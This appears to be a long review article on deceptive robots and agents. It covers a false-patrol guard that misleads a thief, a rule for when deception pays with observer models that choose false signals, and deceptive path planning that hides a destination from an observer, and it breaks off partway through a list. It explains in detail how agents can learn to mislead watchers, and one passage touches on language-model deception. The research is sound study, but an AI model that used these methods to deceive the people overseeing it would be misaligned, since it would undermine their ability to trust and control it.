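False-target patrolling delayed discovery by an average of 2.71 minutes, or 35%. Shim and Arkin report a p-value of 0.0009 from a t-test. The figures in the table give about the same p-value and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.2 minutes for the delay. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

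Individual runs varied a lot. In the first ten runs from each condition, which Shim and Arkin list, discovery took 5.92 to 15 minutes with the false patrol and 3.13 to 12.03 minutes without it. If the runs are paired in the order listed, discovery took longer without the false patrol in three of the ten pairs.

The value of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. In Georgia Tech's news release, Arkin suggested that robots guarding ammunition or supplies on a battlefield could use false patrols to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrived. For that purpose, the average delay matters less than the chance that the supplies are still safe when help arrives. If help took ten minutes, it would have arrived in time in six of the ten listed runs with the false patrol and three of the ten without it. The deception would have made no difference if help took three minutes, which was soon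 enough in all twenty runs, or sixteen minutes, which was too late in all twenty.

### The trials with physical robots

For the physical trials, Shim and Arkin used two Pioneer robots, a wheeled model common in research laboratories. Two blue baskets stood for the full sites and three yellow cones for the empty ones. Shim and Arkin skipped the storing stage and assumed the goods were already in the baskets. With only two full sites, the honest patrol just went back and forth between them, so these trials did not test the transition rule for full sites.

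At first, a person drove the thief towards the guard by remote control to check that the guard would switch patrols. It did, and it kept visiting the cones until the thief left the area. Shim and Arkin then gave the thief its own program. An external camera tracked green cones mounted on the guard, and software sent the thief the guard's position and a signal whenever the guard had stayed in one place for more than three seconds.

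The researchers set time limits of one to ten minutes and ran five trials at each limit, with and without deception. A trial counted as a theft if the thief found a full site within the limit.

| Time limit (minutes) | Thefts with false patrol | Thefts with honest patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 to 10 | 5 of 5 at every limit | 5 of 5 at every limit |

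The two conditions differ only at the three- and four-minute limits. Across all the limits, the thief succeeded in 37 of 50 trials against the deceptive guard and 42 of 50 against the honest one, so the evidence for an effect is a difference of five successful thefts.

One can estimate the delay from the share of trials in which the goods were still safe at each time limit. The false patrol raised that share by three fifths at three minutes and by two fifths at four minutes. Because the limits are one minute apart, this adds up to about one extra minute before discovery. The honest guard's goods lasted about two minutes by the same estimate, so the delay was about 50%. This is proportionally larger than the simulated delay but much less certain, because each condition had only five trials. Even at three minutes, when the goods were safe in all five false-patrol trials and two of the five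 honest ones, the p-value is about 0.17 on an exact test, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

The physical trials show that a real camera can trigger the switch and that a real thief can be slow to find the goods when it does. The simulation gives a much stronger measurement of how much the false patrol helps.

### The fitted curves

Shim and Arkin summarised the physical trials by fitting a curve to the number of thefts at each time limit. The curve has the form y = α + βe^(cx), where x is the time limit in minutes and y is the expected number of thefts out of five. With a negative c, the curve climbs towards a ceiling of five, and it climbs faster when c is further below zero. They print these two equations:

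- With deception: y = 5 − 12.86e^(−0.9x)
- Without deception: y = 5 − 8.06e^(−0.45x)

The thief was slower when the guard deceived it, but the equations as printed imply the opposite. At three minutes, the equation for the deceptive guard gives 4.1 thefts, but there were two. The equation for the honest guard gives 2.9, but there were five.

Exchanging the equations solves the problem, reducing the sum of the squared errors across all ten time limits from 15.6 to 4.3. The printed "convergence rates" also support the exchange. Shim and Arkin define the rate as 1/c and report −2.2188 with deception and −1.1035 without. The value of 1/c is about −2.22 for a curve with c = −0.45 and about −1.11 for one with c = −0.9. The rates are therefore in the correct columns, and only the equations have been swapped. Shim and Arkin based their conclusion on the rates, so the mistake does not affect it.

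With the equations in the right places, both curves cross zero just after one minute, and the gap between each curve and five then shrinks steadily. The absolute value of 1/c is the number of minutes the gap takes to fall to 37% of its earlier value, which is 2.2 with the false patrol and 1.1 without it. If the curves are taken to describe when thefts happen, the average time to discovery is about 3.3 minutes with the false patrol and 2.2 without it. The delay is again about one minute, as expected, since the curves come from the same few thefts.

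### Why the thief finds the goods in the end

Every run included in the simulation averages ended in a theft, and so did every physical trial with a time limit of five minutes or more. The false patrol stops the guard from giving away the location of the goods only while the guard knows that the thief is there.

The guard can still reveal a full site in several ways. Before the guard noticed the thief, the thief may have watched it wait at A long enough to tell that A was full. When the thief moves out of view, the guard returns to visiting the full sites, and the thief may then find it at one of them. The thief may also see the guard when the guard can't see the thief, which could have happened in the physical trials, where the thief did not rely on a camera of its own. Shim and Arkin do not report which of these led to the thefts.

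A simple model shows why such lapses make discovery a matter of time. Suppose the thief takes s minutes on average to come across the guard, and each encounter reveals a full site with probability q. If an encounter doesn't, the thief may lose another w minutes on a trip to an empty site. The thief needs 1/q encounters on average, and all but the last are fruitless, so the average time to discovery is:

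T = s/q + (1/q − 1)w

The chance that the goods are still safe after n encounters is (1 − q)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows unless q is zero. If one encounter in four reveals a full site (q = 0.25), the thief has a 94% chance of finding one within ten encounters. The false patrol can delay discovery by making q smaller or w larger. To prevent discovery altogether, the guard would have to stop visiting the full sites or always see the thief before the thief sees it.

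A thief that remembered the empty sites would need less time. With three full sites and three empty ones, three wasted trips would leave only full sites to choose from. The thief in these experiments never uses this information, so the false patrol can keep delaying it for as long as the run lasts.

### Hiding the full sites or showing false ones

When the guard switches patrols, it stops visiting the full sites, which hides where the supplies are, and starts visiting empty ones, which makes those look full. Shim and Arkin compared a guard that does both with a guard that does neither, so their results can't separate the two effects.

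In the model, the same delay could come entirely from hiding full sites or entirely from showing empty ones. Suppose, using invented inputs, that s is 2.5 minutes and that q, the share of encounters that reveal a full site, is one in three when the guard is honest. With no trips to empty sites, T is 7.5 minutes, close to the simulated average for the honest patrol. If the guard only hides the full sites and q drops to one in four, T rises to 10 minutes. T is also 10 minutes if q stays at one in three but each fruitless encounter sends the thief on a 1.25-minute trip to an empty site.

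Testing the two changes separately would take four kinds of guard.

| What the guard does when it sees the thief | Stops at empty sites | Makes no stops at empty sites |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps visiting full sites | Untried | The honest patrol |
| Stays away from full sites | The false patrol | Untried |

The more important of the untested guards is one that stays away from the full sites and keeps moving, without false stops. If it also delayed the thief by 2.7 minutes, the false stops would be adding nothing to the delay. Staying away may account for much of the delay, because this thief can learn about a full site only by watching the guard wait there. But false stops might help in ways that staying away can't, because they waste the thief's time and may also keep the thief close to the guard, which would then keep it in view and continue the false patrol.

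Even without the extra guards, a record of the thief's movements would have helped. Shim and Arkin describe the physical trials as a test of how often the guard deceived the thief, but they report counts of thefts. A thief that failed to find the goods in three minutes may have gone to an empty cone or may have wandered the whole time, and only a trip to an empty cone would show that it had drawn a false conclusion.

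The distinction between hiding and deception matters for the design, even if an engineer only wants to protect the goods and the two work in combination. If hiding is enough, the guard doesn't need false sites or carefully timed stops, and it doesn't depend on the thief misreading anything.

### A rival that is easy to fool

Both robots follow handwritten rules, and Shim and Arkin set both the thief's threshold and the length of the guard's false stops. In the 2012 review, Arkin used the words "not surprisingly" to introduce the finding that the deception worked. The thief has no way to doubt what it sees, so its program largely determines in advance whether it will fall for the trick. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on that question. They are more informative about how much time the trick gains, given the robots' movements and chance encounters.

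A guard could also beat this thief without deception. The thief identifies a cache only when the guard stays there for longer than three seconds, and the guard never does so at a site that holds three items or fewer. Twelve items split into four caches of three would therefore be safe from the thief indefinitely. A fair test would need a thief that could cope with such a simple precaution, perhaps by counting visits as well as timing them.

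The thief also does not improve with practice. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, by contrast, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker that watches patrol robots and learns from scratch where and when to strike.

The experiments also leave out what a guard loses by visiting empty sites. The guard doesn't defend, repair or restock anything when it reaches a cache, so an honest visit only risks showing the thief where the goods are. In this model, the best guard would never go near its goods. Real guards patrol because their presence is useful, so visiting an empty site takes them away from useful work at the full ones. Time to discovery doesn't measure this loss, so an experiment would also have to record what goes wrong at the full sites while the guard is away, such as a theft by a second thief that the guard hasn't noticed.

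### Later work on deceptive patrols

No other group appears to have repeated the experiments. Shim's undated project page, *Bio-inspired Robot Deception*, lists only the 2012 paper under publications. Shim and Arkin proposed adding more robots and choosing storage sites by how safe they are, among other extensions. More recent researchers have studied deceptive guarding using game theory and probability, mostly through mathematics and simulation.

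*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who knows which one of several sites is valuable and an attacker who doesn't. While the attacker moves through a network of paths, the defender sends resources to one site at a time, and the attacker tries to infer which site is valuable from where they go. Resources sent to a decoy don't reinforce the valuable site, but they may send the attacker the wrong way and give the defender more time to reinforce it.

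For example, suppose the defender can add one unit per step and the attacker will arrive in five steps. An honest defender will have five units at the true site by then, but one that spends the first two steps on a decoy will have only three, so the decoy helps only if it delays the attacker by more than two steps. Pan and colleagues use "purposeful deception" to mean that the defender deceives only when it does better by deceiving. They show how to compute the best strategies for both sides with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. The attacker in their game knows the defender's strategy and reasons by Bayes' rule, which makes it much harder to fool than Shim and Arkin's thief.

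Decoys can be worthwhile even against a thief that does as much damage as possible. *A search game model of the scatter hoarder's problem* treats food storage as a game in which an animal chooses where and how deep to bury its food, and a thief responds in the way that is worst for the animal. In some cases, the animal's best plan includes placing "decoy nuts" above other nuts at the same site. The decoys are real food, so the animal gives up some of its food to protect the rest.

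A patrol can also mislead a thief about when the guard will return. *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2026) starts from patrols like Shim and Arkin's, in which the guard's next stop depends only on its current location. It then lets the next stop also depend on something the thief can't see. In a corridor with four sites in a row, this can be the guard's direction of travel.

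Suppose the guard walks from one end of the corridor to the other and back, without ever turning round in the middle. A thief records where the guard goes from each site. From either middle site, the guard goes left half of the time and right the other half, so the thief concludes that it is choosing at random. A guard that really moved at random would take 25/6, or about 4.2, moves on average to reach the thief's site. The guard that walks end to end takes 47/18, or about 2.6. (Both averages assume that the guard's position and the thief's target are drawn at random, in proportion to how often the guard visits each site.)

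Watching for longer doesn't correct this error. John and colleagues prove that a thief that estimates the odds of each move from its counts will come to believe the guard is following the random patrol. To notice the pattern, the thief would have to consider where the guard had come from as well as where it was. Shim and Arkin's thief eventually finds the goods because the guard keeps going back to them, but this thief could watch indefinitely and still misjudge the patrol. If a theft took three moves, it would expect the guard's average return time to be longer than that, when it is actually shorter.

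## Choosing a false trail with a model of the rival

Shim and Arkin's guard followed a fixed rule, but the hiding robot that Wagner and Arkin described in 2011 made more decisions itself, using a rule to decide whether deception was worthwhile and a model of its rival to choose which false signal to send. The model was the important part, because Wagner and Arkin's thesis was that the better a deceiver knows its rival, the more it succeeds.

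### When deception pays

The rule starts from an outcome matrix, a table that shows what each side gains or loses for every combination of choices. Suppose a robot hides in one of two corridors and a seeker has time to search only one. If the seeker finds the robot, the seeker gains 10 points and the robot loses 10. If the search fails, the scores are reversed.

| | Hider is on the left | Hider is on the right |
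|---|---|---|
| Seeker searches left | Seeker +10, hider −10 | Seeker −10, hider +10 |
| Seeker searches right | Seeker −10, hider +10 | Seeker +10, hider −10 |

Wagner and Arkin summarise a matrix with two numbers from social psychology. Interdependence measures how much a player's outcome depends on what the other player does. In all five of their worked examples, it equals the share of the variation in a player's outcomes that isn't due to the player's own choice. Correspondence measures how far the players' interests agree, and in the same examples it equals the correlation between their outcomes. In the two-corridor game, the hider averages zero wherever it hides, so interdependence is 1, the maximum. Correspondence is −1, the minimum, because one side always gains what the other loses.

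The robot should consider deception if interdependence is above one threshold and correspondence is below another. Wagner and Arkin set these at 0.49 and −0.33. If the deceiver doesn't depend on the rival, it gains nothing by changing the rival's mind, and if their interests agree, it can do as well by being honest. The rule gives these results for five standard situations:

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deceive? |
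|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competition | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust, such as lending a friend money | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |

Wagner and Arkin treat Chicken as a borderline case that depends on the exact payoffs, but with the payoffs they give, it does not qualify for deception under the rule. This seems wrong. In their version, two players who both play safe get 8 each. A player who takes the risk while the other plays safe gets 12 and leaves the other with 4, and if both take the risk they get nothing. A player who falsely convinces the other that it is already committed to the risky move will get 12 instead of 8. The rule fails here because correspondence averages over the whole matrix, while the benefit of a deception depends on the particular choice it changes. The rule is better understood as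 a rough filter than as a calculation of what deception is worth.

To test the filter, Wagner and Arkin generated 1,000 two-by-two matrices with random payoffs, of which 191 met the conditions for deception. In those cases, the deceiver replaced the rival's matrix with a false one, and the rival used it to choose an action. The deceiver earned significantly more than a player that never deceived, even when the replacement succeeded only 80% of the time.

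The simulation left out the hard part of deception by letting the deceiver change the rival's beliefs without sending any signal. The 19.1% figure depends on the two thresholds and on how the computer drew the payoffs, so it is not an estimate of how often deception would be worthwhile in real situations.

### The matrix the rival should believe

Once a situation passes the filter, the robot works out what the rival should believe. The true matrix contains the real payoffs, given the hider's chosen hiding place. The induced matrix contains the payoffs the rival would perceive if the deception worked.

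To construct the induced matrix, the program finds the rival's action that would hurt the deceiver most. It subtracts a constant, k₁, from the rival's payoff for that action and adds another constant, k₂, to the payoffs for all the others. Suppose the hider is in the left corridor of the two-corridor game, so the dangerous action is a search on the left. With both constants set to 20, the seeker's payoffs change as follows:

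| Seeker's action | True payoff | Change | Induced payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| Search right | −10 | +20 | +10 |

A seeker that believed the induced payoffs would search the right corridor. Smaller constants would also work if they added up to more than 20, the gap between the two true payoffs. Very large constants can be a problem because they describe a belief that none of the robot's signals could produce.

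For each possible false signal on its list, the program then predicts how the signal would change the rival's beliefs and calculates the resulting matrix. It sends the signal whose matrix is closest to the induced one.

Wagner and Arkin first measured closeness by comparing the matrices cell by cell, but this gave equal weight to differences that wouldn't affect the rival's choice. They then averaged the payoffs for each of the rival's actions and compared the averages instead. After sending the signal, the deceiver chooses its own action using the true matrix, while the rival acts on whatever it now believes.

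### Predicting what a signal will do

The robot needs its observer model for the prediction step. Wagner and Arkin used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. In their three-corridor version of the game, the hider's location affects where the seeker will notice heat, sound and tracks. The network works backwards from a set of these signals to the probability that the hider is in each corridor.

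If heat, sound and tracks all point to the right corridor, the network predicts that the seeker will believe "right" with probability 0.931 (27/29) and each of the other two corridors with probability 0.0345 (1/29). These figures would result if each signal were three times as likely to appear in the hider's real corridor as in each of the other two, for example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Three agreeing signals would then favour the right corridor over the left by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. One signal alone would make "right" 60% likely, and two would make it 82% likely.

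The program multiplies these probabilities by the payoffs to predict how the seeker will rate its options. Searching right is worth 0.931 × 10 − 0.069 × 10, or about 8.6 points. Searching left is worth about −9.3, so a hider in the left corridor can expect the seeker to go the wrong way.

### Hide-and-seek with eight kinds of seeker

Wagner and Arkin tested their thesis by varying how much the hider knew about the seeker. There were eight types of simulated seeker, one for each combination of infrared sensor, microphone and camera, including none. The hider could plant a heat signature, a sound or a set of tracks. Before hiding, it asked the seeker zero to three yes-or-no questions about its sensors, and the seeker answered truthfully. A real enemy would not reveal its sensors this way, and Wagner and Arkin suggest that a more advanced hider might look for a camera or microphone on the seeker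 instead.

Against a seeker that guesses, the hider should escape about 67% of the time without any deception. It escaped in 78% of runs when it asked no questions and in 95% when it asked all three. Wagner and Arkin give margins of error of three to five percentage points. They report 30 runs for each number of questions, but margins that small would require about 240, the number that 30 runs for each of the eight seeker types would give. With only 30 runs, the evidence for an improvement would be borderline.

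Simple arithmetic predicts nearly the same results. Suppose the hider plants one signal, every seeker that can sense it follows it, and the rest guess. Without any information, the hider picks a signal that half of the seekers can sense:

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 83%

With full information, it can find a signal that works on every type except the seeker with no sensors:

7/8 + 1/8 × 2/3 = 96%

Two questions would work as well as three, because a hider that had heard "no" twice would use the remaining signal anyway. So the simulation supports the thesis, but only for a narrow kind of knowledge. The hider learned what the seeker could perceive, while the seeker drew conclusions the same way throughout.

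The seeker with no sensors was the hardest to deceive. The hider escaped from it only about 66% of the time, as expected from guessing, and did significantly better against seekers with even one sensor. Sensors made these seekers easier to mislead because the only evidence they had was false.

### False tracks with physical robots

For the physical trials, Wagner and Arkin used Rovios, small wheeled robots with webcams, as both hider and seeker. They placed coloured markers along the routes to three hiding places, and the hider usually knocked some over as it drove past. Each robot first made ten trips to each hiding place and recorded which markers fell, so both learned what pattern to expect when the hider wasn't trying to deceive.

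A fallen red marker with the blue and green ones still standing usually meant a trip to the centre. To leave a false trail, the hider drove towards the centre, knocked over the red marker and then turned left or right. Given this pattern, the centre was 85% likely according to the hider's records and 94% likely according to the seeker's, because the seeker's trips had gone differently. (Wagner and Arkin give the 94% figure as the hider's expectation, but it follows from the seeker's data.) The hider's observer model was slightly wrong, but it still predicted the seeker's choice correctly.

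The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials. A seeker that guessed would have missed it in about 13, so the total is weak evidence that the false trails worked. Stronger evidence comes from the 13 trials in which the hider left the trail it intended. It escaped in all of them, which would happen only about once in 200 times against a guessing seeker. In the other seven trials, it knocked over the wrong markers or none, and it escaped twice by luck.

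In two of the five failures, the hider tried to knock over the red marker but missed all the markers. This left every marker standing, which, according to the seeker's records, indicated the right-hand hiding place, where the hider presumably was. In the other three failures, the hider accidentally knocked over a marker that revealed its real location.

Wagner and Arkin deliberately ran no control, arguing that in such a new field even a significant improvement might only show that the control was poor. A useful control would have been a hider that drove straight to its hiding place and left tracks leading there.

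### A weak rival and an endless regress

Wagner and Arkin also warned that a successful result might be evidence "of a weak mark" rather than of good deception. To reduce the problem, they used several types of seeker and limited each game to a single round, so that the experiment wouldn't become a contest between learning programs. The seekers' different sensors changed which signals they detected, but every seeker took any signal it detected at face value.

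A little suspicion would have made a large difference. Take the case in which heat, sound and tracks all point right, with the probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 suggested above. Suppose the seeker thinks there is a probability s that the hider has planted all three signals together in a wrong corridor, chosen at random. Searching right is still the seeker's best choice only if:

0.216(1 − s) > 0.5s + 0.008(1 − s)

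The left side of the inequality covers an honest trail from the right corridor, where all three signals would point right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. The right side covers a hider in the left corridor. If it planted its signals, they would all point right half of the time, and if it left an honest trail, they would all point right with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. The inequality fails once s is above 29%. The threshold is low because honest signals would all agree only 23% of the time, while planted ones always do.

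A hider that expected this suspicion could leave a trail to its real location, and a seeker that anticipated this could follow the trail. Wagner and Arkin recognised that this reasoning can go on forever. Their hider stops after one step, and they did not explore what happens when the rival also models the hider. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy. Researchers who study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, usually limit each agent to a fixed number of reasoning steps instead.

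### How many steps are worth taking

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) modelled the regress one step at a time in a simulated market. A buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller, who saw the choice and knows how far away each fruit was, then sets prices for a second sale.

A naive buyer picks whichever fruit is worth more to it after subtracting the distance. If it walks eight steps for an apple, a seller that assumes the buyer is naive will conclude that it values apples at eight or more and will charge just under that. A buyer that anticipates this will take a nearby apple even if it prefers oranges, so that oranges will be cheaper later. A seller that anticipates the trick ignores the choice of a nearby fruit. A buyer that anticipates this more suspicious seller can deceive it only slightly, mostly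 when the fruits are about equally far away.

This buyer deceived the seller because it maximised its reward using a model of the seller. It was not told to deceive or given a list of false signals. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind produced deception only when combined with conflicting interests, which is close to Wagner and Arkin's condition.

Their results also suggest that extra steps of reasoning soon stop helping. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its deceivers to two levels of reasoning about beliefs, citing earlier evidence that deeper levels add little. *AVCORP* (2026), which covers detecting deception by language-model agents, describes the deceiver as working one level above its target. An investigator must then model how the deceiver models the investigator, so each side has a reason to go one level further.

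People seem better at the deceiver's side of this than at the detective's. Teo, Wu and colleagues, in *Leave a trace* (2025), asked 100 people to plan routes to and from a fridge for cartoon flatmates who drop crumbs on the way back. When the snack was stolen and the thief wanted to avoid blame, people made the return journey about two tiles longer on average but left the outward journey, which dropped no crumbs, about the same. In the model that Teo and colleagues compared with these routes, a thief minimises this cost:

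w × path length + (1 − w) × probability of being accused

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the thief avoids detours. Wagner and Arkin's program has no such weight and picks the most convincing signal without considering the effort needed to send it.

Another 100 people played detective. Those who knew the thief might be deceptive gave less certain answers, as the model predicted. However, a simple formula based on the distances between the flatmates, the fridge and the crumbs fitted their answers better than the model. They may have become more cautious without working out what a deceptive thief would do.

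### Rivals that notice something is wrong

A rival can resist deception without reasoning as deeply as the deceiver. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates 12 rounds of a game in which a sender offers to share some money and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The deceptive sender opens with a generous offer so that the receiver thinks its offers are random, then offers very little. The receiver accepts because refusing wouldn't influence a random sender.

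The receiver defended itself by checking whether the offers and its total earnings were typical of any kind of sender it knew. If they weren't, it stopped cooperating, which hurt both sides. The deceptive sender could foresee this and made better offers to avoid it. Similarly, a seeker that had followed three sets of tracks to empty corridors could stop trusting tracks without understanding the hider's plan. Wagner and Arkin's seekers could not do this because each game lasted only one round.

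The drawback is that, at strict settings, the receiver also turned against senders whose offers really were random, and so earned less. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes a similar problem in simulated agents that reason too deeply. They mistake a sincere partner's behaviour for trickery and do worse as a result.

### Building or learning the observer model

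Wagner and Arkin wrote the structure of their observer model by hand. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which process both images and text, could manage without a hand-written observer model. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward and had to guide or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expression and a few spoken answers. None of the 11 models could both send clear signals and respond to them, and instructions to reason about the other agent's beliefs made no reliable difference. The largest model had about 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show what leading models can do.

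A system with a separate, hand-designed module for tracking beliefs did succeed. This appears to support Wagner and Arkin's approach, but it is weak evidence that the module produced misleading movements. When the system was supposed to mislead, its movement and gaze still pointed mostly towards the reward, and the other agent tended to go the opposite way. That agent may have distrusted the system or relied on what it said.

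A deceiver may also not know how its rival thinks or when the rival is watching. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025) criticises earlier methods for usually assuming that the deceiver knows both. Its agent learns while acting under a supervisor that looks only occasionally. A running estimate based on theory of mind sets how closely the agent must keep to its expected behaviour at each moment. Wagner and Arkin's hider needed no such estimate because its seeker looked at the markers once, after the hider had finished with them.

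## Moving so that the destination is misread

In deceptive path planning, the rival watches the journey and can change its guess at every step, unlike Wagner and Arkin's seeker. The deceiver has to reach one of several goals, and the rival knows the possible goals but not which one is real. Masters and Sardina give the example of a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one.

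Shim and Arkin's guard could keep visiting empty sites for as long as the thief was in view, but a convoy reveals its destination when it stops there. The convoy can therefore mislead an observer for only part of the journey, and the detours this requires usually make the journey longer. Much of the research is about how far into the journey the deceiver can hide its destination and how much extra distance this takes.

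### How the rival guesses the goal

The rival assumes that the agent wants to take an efficient route to its goal, so a goal seems more likely when the path so far is close to a most efficient route there. Suppose a woman leaves a house that is ten minutes' walk from both the bank and the station. After six minutes, she is four minutes from the station and nine from the bank. Going to the station would still take her ten minutes in total, but going to the bank would take 15, five more than the direct route, so the station is the better guess.

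Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), turn this extra cost into a probability. They adapted the formula from earlier work by Ramirez and Geffner:

P(g) = α × e^(−βΔ) ÷ (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Δ = cost(s, O, g) − cost(s, g)

- g is one of the possible goals, and P(g) is the probability that the rival gives it.
- s is the place where the agent started.
- O is the list of places where the rival has seen the agent, in order.
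- cost(s, O, g) is the cost of the cheapest path from s to g that passes through all of those places.
- cost(s, g) is the cost of the cheapest path from s to g.
- Δ is the difference between the two, or the extra cost of reaching g by the agent's route.
- e is the constant 2.718.
- β is a positive number that sets how strictly the rival expects efficient movement. Above 1, even small detours count heavily against a goal, and below 1 the rival is more tolerant.
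- α is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

In this version, the rival starts by treating every goal as equally likely. For the walker, Δ is 0 for the station and 5 for the bank. The rival is 99% sure that the walker is heading for the station when β is 1, but only 65% sure when β is 0.2.

The distance already travelled adds the same amount to Δ for every goal, so the rival can leave it out and compare how much closer the agent has come to each goal. This shortcut ranks the goals in the same order but often gives them different probabilities. In tests with inefficient routes through maps of connected rooms, it gave exactly the same probabilities as the original method in only 24% to 37% of cases.

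The shortcut lets a rival prepare a map that shows the most likely goal at every location. It also makes the rival easy to exploit, because its ranking of goals ignores how the agent reached its current position. An agent that walked up to the door of the bank and turned away gets the same ranking as one that came to the same spot by the shortest route.

### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the true goal looks more probable than any other goal, and deceptive otherwise. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on a path, after which the true goal always looks the most probable.

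Counting steps is a poor way to judge how late the deception ends, because an agent can add steps by circling a false target without getting any closer to its goal. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, an agent deceives the rival for 312 steps but still has 200 to travel when the deception ends. Another deceives it for only 203 steps but has just ten left. The second path protects the destination better, although the deception ends sooner. Masters and Sardina therefore measure how close the agent is to its goal when the deception ends.

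How close can the agent get? Suppose it is travelling from a false target to the true goal by the cheapest path. Let a be the cost from the start to the true goal, b the cost from the start to the false target, and c the cost between the true goal and the false target. When the agent has r left to go, it is c − r from the false target. The two goals look equally likely when the agent's distance from each has changed by the same amount since the start:

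r − a = (c − r) − b

2r = c + a − b

r = (c + a − b) ÷ 2

Masters and Sardina derive this formula. If the goals are 6 apart and each is 10 from the start, r is (6 + 10 − 10) ÷ 2, or 3. The table shows an agent that goes to the false target first and then to the true goal, with β set to 1.

| Position of the agent | Extra cost for true goal | Extra cost for false target | Probability of true goal |
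|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| At the false target | 6 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 5 from the true goal | 6 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 from the true goal | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 from the true goal | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| At the true goal | 6 | 12 | 99.8% |

If the distance between any two points is the same in both directions, no other approach lets the agent get closer to the true goal before revealing it. An agent at distance x from the true goal must be at least c − x from the false target, where c is the shortest distance between the two. Otherwise, the route through the agent's position would be shorter than c. When x is less than r, the true goal always looks more likely.

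The formula also shows which false targets are worth using. If the false target is 14 from the start instead of 10, r falls to 1, and if it is 6, r rises to 5. The best false target lies beyond the true goal, so that the agent passes close to the true goal on its way to the false target. If the true goal is on an optimal path to the false target, r is zero and the two look equally likely until the agent stops.

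When there are several false targets, Masters and Sardina calculate r for each and use the smallest. If the map is made of separate locations and none is at exactly that distance, the deception ends slightly earlier. Masters and Sardina later extended the framework to continuous space in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*.

The table shows a weakness in this rival. When the agent is three units from the true goal, its route is 60% longer than the direct path to either goal, which is odd whichever goal it wants. The formula compares the goals only with each other, so the rival is undecided when it should be suspicious. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) revises the formula so that the rival adjusts its confidence when an agent moves inefficiently, whether from deceit or ordinary irrationality.

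### The price in distance

In the example, going by way of the false goal makes the trip 16 units long instead of 10. On open ground, the agent could save most of the extra distance by walking up the line midway between the goals and turning towards the true one at the end. That route is about 12.5 units long and also keeps the rival undecided until the agent is 3 units from its goal. The longer route makes the rival almost certain of the wrong goal for much of the way, while the shorter one only hides the true goal.

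Masters and Sardina compared four such strategies on 50 problems taken from video-game maps, each with three possible goals besides the true one. The first strategy went to a false goal and then to the true one. The other three headed for a point between the goals where the true one was about to become the most likely. One went there directly, another favoured the false goal when it had a choice of routes, and the third avoided every location where the true goal would look most likely. The last two columns give the share of paths that were deceptive halfway to the radius r and just before it.

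| Route | Average cost | Extra cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path | 215.9 | none | 40% | 12% |
| By way of a false target | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Directly to the point between | 245.2 | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, favouring the false target | 245.6 | 14% | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding truthful locations | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Careful hiding added 15% to the distance travelled, about a fifth of what a visit to a false target added. The route took over 700 times as long to compute as the other two hiding routes, but only because the program worked out the probabilities as it went. Preparing a map of these probabilities in advance would remove most of that delay.

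The two scores of 100% are less impressive than they look because the simulated rival reasoned as the planner assumed, and the last strategy avoids any step where this rival would guess correctly. Path efficiency is the more useful result. Even an agent that took the most efficient path, with no intention to deceive, misled the rival at the halfway point of 40% of its journeys because its goal lay in roughly the same direction as another.

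Masters and Sardina assume that the rival doesn't expect deception, which they consider reasonable for a first or only encounter. They also expect a person to be harder to fool than their program, because someone who sees an agent reach a false target and keep moving will realise at once that it was going somewhere else.

### What people believed when they watched a robot

In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) showed deceptive movement to human observers. Their longer 2015 article describes seven studies. Most use two possible goals, and success is the share of people who guess the wrong one.

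They first asked six novices and a professional animator to show how a robot should deceive by drawing paths for a disc on a screen in 11 layouts. In 67% of cases, the novices exaggerated, making the disc veer towards the wrong goal before it went to the right one. In 14%, they switched back and forth between the goals, in 7% they went directly to the wrong goal first, and in 5% they kept the path ambiguous for as long as possible. These percentages are only rough because they come from six people, but exaggeration was clearly the most common strategy.

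Dragan and colleagues then wrote a program that could produce the three main kinds of motion. It assumes much the same rival as Masters and Sardina's work does. The program adjusts a path little by little to meet one of these objectives:

- **Exaggerated motion** makes the wrong goal as probable as possible along the whole path.
- **Switching motion** favours the wrong goal in the first and third quarters of the journey and the true goal in the second and fourth.
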